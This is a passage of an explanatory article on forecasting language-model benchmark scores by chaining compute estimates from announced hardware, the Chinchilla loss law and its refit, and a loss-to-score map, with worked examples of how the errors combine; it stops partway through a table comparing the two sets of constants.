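# Forecasting AI capabilities by chaining two scaling laws, and how the errors combine

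## The forecast and its three steps

A chained forecast predicts how well a language model will score on a task before anyone has trained it. The forecaster estimates from a developer's hardware how much computation and text the training run will use, puts those amounts into a fitted formula for how well the model will predict text, and then uses a second fitted curve to convert that result into a task score. Developers want such forecasts because they can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that governments and economists have an interest too, since they have to plan regulation, taxation and safety measures for systems that do not exist yet.

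### Compute, loss and scores

A language model is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. For GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, the number of parameters (N) is 175 billion and the number of training tokens (D) is 300 billion.

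Training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual approximation, C ≈ 6ND. The factor of six arises because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For GPT-3, C is about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

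Loss measures how badly the model predicts text held out from training. The loss on each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%, on the right token. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

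Loss falls with scale roughly as a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, as long as data is plentiful. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, still leave about 59% of the original loss. The improvement is slow but very regular, and on logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line that is easy to extend.

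Task scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and are usually the percentage of right answers. On many benchmarks, random guessing scores well above zero, such as 25% on four-choice questions. A score of 70% on a four-choice test is therefore 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score, since (70 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.6. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) rescale scores this way before fitting anything in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They estimate the chance level by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, rather than assuming it. Chance is practically zero when the model has to write out an answer, as in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

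### The chain

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 hypothetical chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The total training compute is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for the most efficient split of compute between model size and training data, the model will have about 540 billion parameters and train on about 11 trillion tokens of text.

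| Step | Goes in | Comes out | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Hardware estimate | Chips, their speed, running time | C, then N and D | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 540 billion parameters, 11 trillion tokens |
| 2. Loss law | N and D, or C alone | Loss | About 1.8 nats per token |
| 3. Score map | Loss | Task score | 80%, say |

The loss in the table comes from a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted to their own models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The score is a placeholder. The same formula gives a loss of about 2.0 for GPT-3's parameters and tokens, so a run with 110 times GPT-3's compute lowers the loss by about 0.2 nats. The score map has to predict any difference between the two models' scores from that small change in loss.

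Steps 2 and 3 are the two scaling laws that the method chains. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* (2024) defines a scaling law narrowly, as a function that estimates the loss of a costly model from cheaper ones. Only the loss law fits that definition, but forecasters also call the score map a scaling law because it too is a curve fitted to existing models and extended to one that nobody has trained. The forecast is score = g(L(N, D)), where L is the loss law and g is the score map. Step 1 supplies N and D, mostly through arithmetic on uncertain facts about hardware.

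### Why go through loss

A forecaster can also skip the chain and make a direct forecast by fitting a single curve to scores plotted against compute. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this with models of 36 sizes spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, and found that overall performance followed a fairly smooth S-curve.

Benchmark scores show no trend to extend when the available models all sit at the bottom of the S-curve. Delphi is a series of models that Marin, an open research community, trained with one recipe at compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the series stays at the noise floor on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP, and that the largest model scores 25.9%. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, scores stay near chance even while the probabilities behind them steadily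 improve, according to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

Scores are harder to predict than loss because they discard information. If the right answer's probability rises from 1% to 10% while one wrong answer stays at 12%, the loss on the right answer drops by 2.3 nats, but the model still gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share dropped to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to count only the listed choices, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further. Whether the model picks the right choice depends on the probability of the wrong choices, which changes with scale much less predictably.

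Using loss avoids the floor only in step 2. The score map must still be fitted to some models that score above the floor, because otherwise the data don't show how scores rise as loss falls. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both steps to only the smaller Delphi models, the chain predicted essentially zero for the larger ones and missed by 16 to 24 percentage points. The error came from the score map, which had been fitted to near-zero scores, and not from the loss law.

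### Laboratories and outside forecasters

The difficulty of each step depends heavily on who is forecasting. A laboratory often knows its compute in advance because, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, it knows how many chips it has and how long it wants to use them. It also chooses N and D, so step 1 barely needs a forecast. For step 2, it can train a "ladder" of small models with the same data and recipe as the large one. Marin did this for Delphi and put its forecast on record beforehand. The predicted final loss for the largest run (25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens) was within 0.2% of the actual value, and the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run.

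Even a laboratory can lack suitable models for step 3. Marin's own small models scored near chance, so it fitted the score map to other developers' models. Van Adrichem and colleagues object that this isn't a realistic option for a frontier developer, whose next model will be larger than any base model the public can download. Their objection seems right for a benchmark that only the next model will begin to solve, but it matters less for one on which existing models already score 50%.

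An outside forecaster starts with much less information. Most of the inputs to step 1 are guesses, and they can be far off. Stephen McAleese's *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* (2023) compares a guess of 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-4 with a later estimate about four times as high. The loss law has to come from someone else's publication, so it depends on their text and how they split it into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning, so a loss of 1.9 from one laboratory need not match a loss of 1.9 from another. For the score map, the outsider usually pools whatever models have published results. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) judge that fits across different model families are less accurate for guiding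 the development of any particular one.

Outsiders also tend to care about released products, which go through post-training, a stage after text prediction that includes reinforcement learning. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a loss-like measure followed model size much less cleanly across four post-trained families than it did for Delphi, so they considered the chain infeasible for those families.

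When a laboratory's chain works, it therefore provides good evidence about steps 2 and 3 under one recipe, but almost none about an outsider's forecast of a rival's model. McAleese acknowledges this by assuming that OpenAI, which had full access to its own information, probably made better predictions of GPT-4.

### From the loss laws to the first forecasts

The method became possible in January 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss follows power laws in parameters, data and compute, some of them across more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded from these curves that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

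The first public chained forecasts followed quickly. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) related the benchmark scores of eight models from the GPT-3 paper to their losses, then used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to extrapolate those losses. Finnveden later checked the extrapolations against newer models.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded, contrary to the earlier advice on splitting compute, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, a model four times its size, and beat it on a wide range of tasks. Forecasters could therefore no longer predict the loss from a compute estimate alone, and also had to know or guess how the developer would divide the compute between model size and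 data.

McAleese's forecast of GPT-4 appeared in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI had also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate for models with up to a thousand times less compute, then extrapolated to GPT-4. This method is closer to a direct forecast than to a chained one.

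During 2024 the chain became a standard research tool, though researchers differed about which quantity should link the two laws. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used loss on general web text to predict the average error over many tasks. Meta's Llama 3 team used the model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers, then converted that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The choice matters for an outsider, who can estimate a loss on general text from a published law but can't compute a loss on benchmark answers for a model that nobody outside the laboratory has run.

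### The charge of compounding noise

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue most directly against the chain. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted chained and direct forecasts to the same runs, and found that the direct ones extrapolated better. They say the two-step method "compounds errors from each stage" because inaccuracies in the predicted loss grow when they pass through the score map. If that holds generally, forecasters would do better to skip the loss step and predict scores directly.

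But "compounds" could mean several things, and one can be true without the others. It might mean only that both steps contribute some error, which is true of almost any two-step calculation, and the effect is modest. If the loss law's error typically shifts the score by 3 points, the score map's own error is typically 4 points, and the two are independent, the combined error is typically 5 points.

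The claim that errors are amplified is stronger, and whether it holds depends on the slope of the score map. Where the score rises by 2 points for every 0.01 nats, an error of 0.02 nats shifts the predicted score by 4 points. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, which is almost flat, the same error barely changes it. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that small errors in the intermediate measure became large errors in accuracy for the largest Delphi model, which sits close to the steepest part of its score map.

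Errors can also go in the same direction. If a forecaster underestimates the compute and also ignores better training methods, both errors make the forecast too low, and the 3 points and the 4 points add up to 7. If the errors go in opposite directions, they partly cancel, which makes the forecasting method look more accurate than it is.

Someone choosing a method mostly wants to know whether the chain has larger errors than a direct forecast from the same models. Amplification doesn't settle that, because a direct curve from compute to score is just as steep where scores rise quickly, and a wrong guess about the hardware throws off both forecasts.

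## Estimating training compute and data from announced hardware

Companies announce chips and data centres more readily than they publish the compute of a training run. To get from one to the other, an outside forecaster multiplies five factors:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time × share of the cluster

Peak speed is in FLOP per second and running time is in seconds. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. The share is the fraction of the cluster's chips used for this run.

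Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of over 3,700 AI models, applies the same formula to released models when the developer has described the hardware but not the compute. This calculation needs no share, because it counts only the chips in the run. Its guide to the database, *Estimation*, gives the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 model that took roughly 2,500 V100-days (one V100 chip running for one day each). A V100 performs at most 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. With an assumed utilisation of 30% and 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

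When a developer has published a model's design and data, Epoch AI prefers to count the training operations directly, as 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data, because this avoids guessing the hardware utilisation. When the design and hardware are both secret, it sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. Using those estimates to fit scores to compute would be circular, so Epoch advises leaving them out. For a model that doesn't exist yet, outsiders can usually use only the hardware formula.

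### The five factors

Announcements of chip counts often don't specify the type of chip. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would have "well over 1 million GPUs" online by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that this plausibly meant a mix of A100s, H100s and Blackwells, three successive generations of Nvidia chip. Their 16-bit peak speeds are about 0.3, 1 and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the combined peak of a million chips could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

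Press reports also get the unit wrong. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* is correct in its headline, but its text says server racks instead of GPUs. Each of those racks holds 72 GPUs, so a forecaster who relied on the text would overestimate the number of GPUs by a factor of 72. A correct product name can also lead to an error of a factor of two, because the GB200 module contains two Blackwell chips. Expressing all hardware in H100-equivalents, as Epoch does for data centres, removes most of this confusion.

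A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Recent Nvidia chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its format. This is the right convention here because the loss law's inputs are parameters and tokens, which determine the number of operations. But the forecaster still has to know which peak speed an estimate is based on. Epoch's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical cluster of 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs with a combined speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP per second. That is 5.4 × 10¹⁵ per GPU, about double the 16-bit peak, so the estimate is evidently for 8-bit training. At 16 bits, the same cluster would do about half as many operations per second.

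Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% of peak as typical utilisation for large runs. Across the 22 models with usable figures, it found that utilisation had risen by a factor of only about 1.1 a year, so this is the factor that changes least from one forecast to the next. The usual mistake is to pair utilisation with the wrong peak. Meta reported 390 × 10¹² FLOP per second per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model that it was training in 2025 with 8-bit numbers on 32,000 GPUs. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, puts this at about 20% utilisation, measured against the 8-bit peak. Against the 16-bit peak it would be 39%. Someone who assumed a typical 40% of the 8-bit peak would overestimate Behemoth's compute by a factor of two.

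Training runs for frontier language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which also argues that runs much longer than nine months aren't worthwhile. Suppose a run has to finish on a given date and lasts T years. It uses the chips and methods available when it starts, so starting earlier adds computing time but means older technology. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch's median estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

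The share of a company's chips used for a training run is the hardest factor to guess from outside, because the chips also answer users' requests and run experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its compute for serving users, which left a little over half for all training and research. Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs, less than a third of the 100,000 or more that Nesov thinks the company should have had.

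The hundred thousand Blackwell chips used to train GPT-6 Astra equal about 250,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's data, the Texas site where OpenAI trained it, Stargate Abilene, had that capacity from December 2025 until at least late March 2026, and about 510,000 H100-equivalents by late May. So the run used either all of the site's winter capacity or about half of its late-May capacity. Half seems likelier because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.5, released in April, there, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*.

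### A worked estimate

In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach about 1.0 million H100-equivalents that November. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they would total 10²¹ FLOP per second. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said 400,000 GPUs are planned for Astra's successor, and 400,000 Blackwell chips would also total 10²¹ FLOP per second. The two figures may well describe the same buildings, so their agreement mainly confirms the conversion between chip types.

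Suppose the next model trains there for 100 days on half of the chips.

| Factor | Value | Uncertain by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the cluster (chips × peak) | 10²¹ FLOP per second | 1.3 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 1.3 |
| Running time | 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) | 2 |
| Share of the cluster | 50% | 3 |
| Total | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.9 |

The total is about three times the training compute of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. Grok 4 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run known to Epoch AI before Astra.

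"Uncertain by a factor of 2" means that the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. The 1.3 for utilisation, for example, nearly covers Epoch's 30–50% range. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and if the errors are independent the combined factor comes from adding the squared logarithms and taking the root:

√((ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 1.35, and e^1.35 ≈ 3.9

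The range is then about 4 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If every factor is off in the same direction, the errors multiply (1.3 × 1.3 × 2 × 3) and the total is off by a factor of about 10.

The share is the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would narrow the combined factor from 3.9 to 2.2, while knowing the utilisation exactly would narrow it only to 3.8. Research time is therefore much better spent on how the company divides its chips than on chip specifications. The uncertainty in the share is also lopsided. The share can fall from 50% to 17%, but it can't triple unless the company links a second site to the first, so the top of the range deserves less weight than the bottom.

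The errors are partly independent. A company aiming for a fixed amount of compute can use fewer chips for longer, so that the errors in share and running time offset each other. But a company that is short of chips, or has lost faith in very large runs, will cut both. In the case of Behemoth, a forecaster who assumed all of 100,000 H100s, 40% utilisation of the 16-bit peak and 100 days would have calculated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov's estimate from Meta's figures is 5 × 10²⁵, seven times lower. At the speed Meta reported, 32,000 GPUs would need about 46 days for that. The assumed utilisation was nearly right, but the share was three times too high and the running time two times too high, so the combined error is outside a 3.9-fold range.

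Epoch AI marks each entry in its database as Confident, Likely or Speculative, meaning a 90% interval of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. An entry is Confident if only the utilisation is missing. Entries that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time, such as GPT-4's, are typically Speculative. A forecast of an unreleased model usually has at least as many gaps. A factor of 3.9 is therefore defensible only with real evidence about the running time and the share, and a factor of 10 seems a better default for an outsider.

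### From compute to parameters and tokens

A loss law that takes N and D needs the compute divided between them. The forecaster assumes a ratio r of tokens to parameters and puts D = rN into C = 6ND:

N = √(C / 6r) and D = √(rC / 6)

With 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter from Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla experiments, N is 3.5 trillion parameters and D is 71 trillion tokens. N and D are both proportional to the square root of compute, C, so if C is ten times too high, they are each only 3.2 times too high.

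Sparse models make the split harder. In a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. Epoch AI notes that the N in C = 6ND must then be the number of active parameters. The hypothetical model in Epoch's piece on decentralised training has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, so using the total would overestimate the compute by a factor of 18.

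Sparsity also changes the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) concludes from published experiments that a model with eight times as many total as active parameters should train on three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. For a model with thirty times as many total as active parameters, the multiple is six. Nesov's ratio for this sparser model is 240 tokens per active parameter, which implies about 120 for the eightfold model and 40 for a dense one. The same 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP can therefore produce very different models, depending on their sparsity.

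| Design | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 3.5 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 71 trillion |
| 8 times as many total as active | 120 | 1.4 trillion | 12 trillion | 170 trillion |
| 30 times as many total as active | 240 | 1.0 trillion | 31 trillion | 245 trillion |

These ratios are educated guesses. Nesov expects the best ratio to stay roughly constant as compute grows, but a reader of his post pointed to Farseer, a newer loss law in which it keeps rising. The Farseer experiments stop at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, half a million times less than the run in the example, so they can't show which view is right for a frontier model. Companies also deliberately train smaller models on more text than the best ratio calls for, because smaller models are cheaper to serve to millions of users.

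Developers may not have enough text. DCLM-Pool, a standard collection of raw web pages, holds 240 trillion tokens, but much of it is junk. If a developer has 50 trillion tokens worth using, the sparsest design in the table needs 4.9 times as much. The developer can repeat the text, since up to about five passes seem to do little harm, or make the model larger and train it on fewer tokens. Nesov assumes that developers will split the shortfall evenly between the two. The square root of 4.9 is 2.2, so the developer would go through the text 2.2 times, for a total of 110 trillion tokens, and make the model 2.2 times larger. The product ND, and so the compute, stays the same.

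In Nesov's projections the shortfall is 4.5-fold in 2028 and 15-fold in 2031, when the largest models would be about four times bigger than they would be with unlimited text. These projections depend on how much usable text the laboratories hold. Laboratories also collect code, images and data from their own users, in amounts outsiders can't see. A forecaster should therefore run the loss law with two or three splits between model size and data. D in the formula counts every pass over the data, so the forecaster should also record how much of the data is unique.

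### Moving the estimate to a later date

A forecast for 2028 needs an estimate of the hardware that will be available then. Epoch AI estimates the capacity and construction dates of individual sites from satellite images and permits. In June 2026 it reported that the record capacity for a single data centre had doubled every seven months since 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. Colossus 1, then xAI's site, held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 in May 2026. In November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch had expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July 2026, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Its data covers 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so a company may have a large site that isn't listed.

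Other growth rates measure different things, and forecasters easily mix them up.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3 times |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times |
| AI computing capacity sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5 times |
| Compute of frontier training runs since 2020 | 5 times (90% interval 4 to 6) |
| Length of frontier training runs since 2020 | 1.4 times |

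Power grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. Worldwide sales of capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI finds that growth has since settled at 2.5 times a year. Spending on compute also grows at different rates across companies, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put at four times a year for Anthropic and three times for OpenAI in November 2026.

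Training compute has grown faster than hardware capacity partly because training runs have become longer. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that training compute had grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. Each year, chips became 1.41 times faster, runs used 1.69 times as many chips, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. These rates multiply to somewhat less than 4.2 because some models lack data on some factors. In the current figures, capacity at the largest site grows 3.3 times a year and run length grows 1.4 times, which together imply that compute grows 4.6 times a year, close to the observed 5.

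Once runs reach the limit of about nine months, longer runs can no longer contribute to growth in training compute. Epoch AI points out that developers could compensate by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several sites. If they don't, growth falls to about 3.3 times a year. Assuming a rate of 5 instead of 3.3 raises a one-year estimate by about half. Over three years, compute grows 125 times at the higher rate and 36 times at the lower one, a larger gap than most of the uncertainties in the worked example.

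In 2024, Epoch AI judged in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Reaching that from 1.5 × 10²⁷ at the end of 2026 would take growth of 3.4 times a year for four years, which the hardware trend still roughly supports. Epoch added that whether such runs happen would depend on developers' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

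### When the hardware does not go into one large run

An estimate based on hardware can fail even when every factor in the formula is right, because it assumes that the company wants a larger training run. This happened with GPT-5. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, and Transformer notes that continuing this pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If those were all as fast as H100s, half of them running for 100 days at 35% utilisation would have produced about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Forecasts from either the trend or the hardware would have predicted an increase in training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5, released that February.

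Epoch's main explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, most language models used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training, the text-prediction stage, than for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training much more productive. In Epoch's example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Epoch says this tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

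OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which would have given it both benefits. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time and chips. Post-training needs many experiments, which cost more on a larger model, and data that take time to collect. Meanwhile, OpenAI faced pressure from rivals, especially Anthropic with its coding models. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would also have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which You told Transformer "would be pretty irresponsible" given what else the company needed them for.

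Another reason, according to Nesov in *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, is that OpenAI lacked enough of the newer large-memory racks to serve a bigger model cheaply to all its users, and would not have enough until mid to late 2026. Epoch is less sure that serving costs mattered much, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it (trained a smaller model to imitate it). The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a small GPT-5, followed by a larger model once the hardware arrived, would fit both.

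OpenAI's total use of compute kept growing throughout this period. Epoch AI estimates from reported projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The money went into experiments rather than one final training run, so someone who forecast OpenAI's hardware correctly could still have been badly wrong about GPT-5's training compute.

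OpenAI wasn't alone in this. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute, while the compute of the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it more than fiftyfold over the same period. The largest models, such as Behemoth, weren't clearly the best. A forecaster has to decide early whether to predict the compute of the largest models or of the best-performing ones, because a trend fitted to the largest runs overstates the compute of the models people use.

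In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that the gains from small amounts of post-training compute would run out. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and each increase after that would take as much compute as a larger pre-training run. Epoch also listed possible obstacles, such as a shortage of good text or of reinforcement learning tasks.

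The prediction appears to have come true. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as "a new base, as a new pre-train" (quoted in LifeArchitect's *GPT 6*). In September, OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, in its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark saying much the same and makes clear that the GPUs were for pre-training.

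The size of the increase is much less certain, because OpenAI gave only the number of GPUs and we have to estimate the compute from the formula. At 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 35% utilisation, 100,000 Blackwell chips produce about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A plausible guess for GPT-4.5 is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from 100,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation. Astra's chips would have passed that in 40 days, so the claim that it used more compute is fairly safe even if its run was short.

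Whether Astra reached 10²⁷ FLOP is less certain. Earlier, You had told Transformer that a new pre-training run of that size probably wouldn't happen until 2027. On the same assumptions, Astra would have needed 132 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, or half that with 8-bit numbers at equal utilisation. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 used 1.3 × 10²⁷, which would also put the milestone in 2026. The answer also depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch had asked whether a model's total should include the compute of a larger model that writes its training data, and Franzen reports that earlier models played a major part in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. The loss law in the next step was fitted to runs without such help, so the forecaster should apply it only to the operations of the run itself.

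## Predicting loss from compute and data

For the second step, the most widely used loss law is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs, known as the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that come out of the fit.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, the words "my sister is called" don't determine which name comes next. A/N^α is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a limited sample of text with a limited number of updates. Both of these terms shrink towards zero as the model and its training data grow, but E stays constant.

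Hoffmann and colleagues printed E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The source file of their paper has more digits for three of these (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849), and the extra digits matter. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

- Size penalty: (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392 ≈ 4,770, and 406.4/4,770 ≈ 0.0852
- Data penalty: (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.2849 ≈ 2,887, and 410.7/2,887 ≈ 0.1423
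- Loss: 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423 ≈ 1.921

With the printed exponents, the predicted loss is 1.937. Nearly all of the difference from the unrounded result comes from rounding 0.2849 to 0.28, which increases the data penalty by about 15%.

### How flat the curve is

E makes up 88% of Chinchilla's loss, so more compute can only reduce the other 12%. If the developer doubles the compute by increasing N and D by a factor of √2 each, the size penalty falls to 0.0757 and the data penalty to 0.1289. This lowers the loss from 1.921 to 1.898, or by 1.2%.

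Doubling compute lowers the predicted loss even less for larger models. The dense version of the 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run in the previous section (3.5 trillion parameters, 71 trillion tokens) has a predicted loss of 1.762, and doubling its compute lowers this by 0.4%.

Even a large error in the compute estimate, such as one from guessing at the hardware, changes the predicted loss only slightly. If the compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3.9 in either direction, the predicted loss lies between 1.750 and 1.778. If it is uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, compute spans a hundredfold range, but the predicted loss lies between 1.742 and 1.791, a range of less than 3%.

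The same flatness also magnifies any error in the law when we express it as compute. A 1% error in the loss is equivalent to about a doubling of compute at Chinchilla's scale, and to a factor of seven at 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A law accurate to 1% may therefore introduce more error than a rather poor hardware estimate. A small error in loss can still become a large error in the score where the map from loss to score is steep.

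### Two sets of constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) tried to reproduce the formula and got different constants. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered data for 245 runs from a figure in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They left out five runs that used very little training text for the size of the model, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

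| Constant | Original (unrounded) | Refit | Standard error of refit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The original fit stopped too early. Fitting software adjusts the constants until further changes reduce the total error by less than a small threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement smaller, so the software stopped before it reached the best values. They have confirmed this. The early stop also explains the strangely narrow confidence interval they reported for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

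The refit is the better choice for new work, but it uses only 240 of the 400 or more original runs. Its loss values were read from the colours in a plot and are accurate only to within about 0.01.

The two sets of constants give these losses for the same models:

| Model | Original | Refit | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.976 | 2.009 | 0.03 |
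| Chinchilla (70 billion, 1.4 trillion) | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.05 |
| 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP run (540 billion, 11 trillion) | 1.815 | 1.893 | 0.08 |
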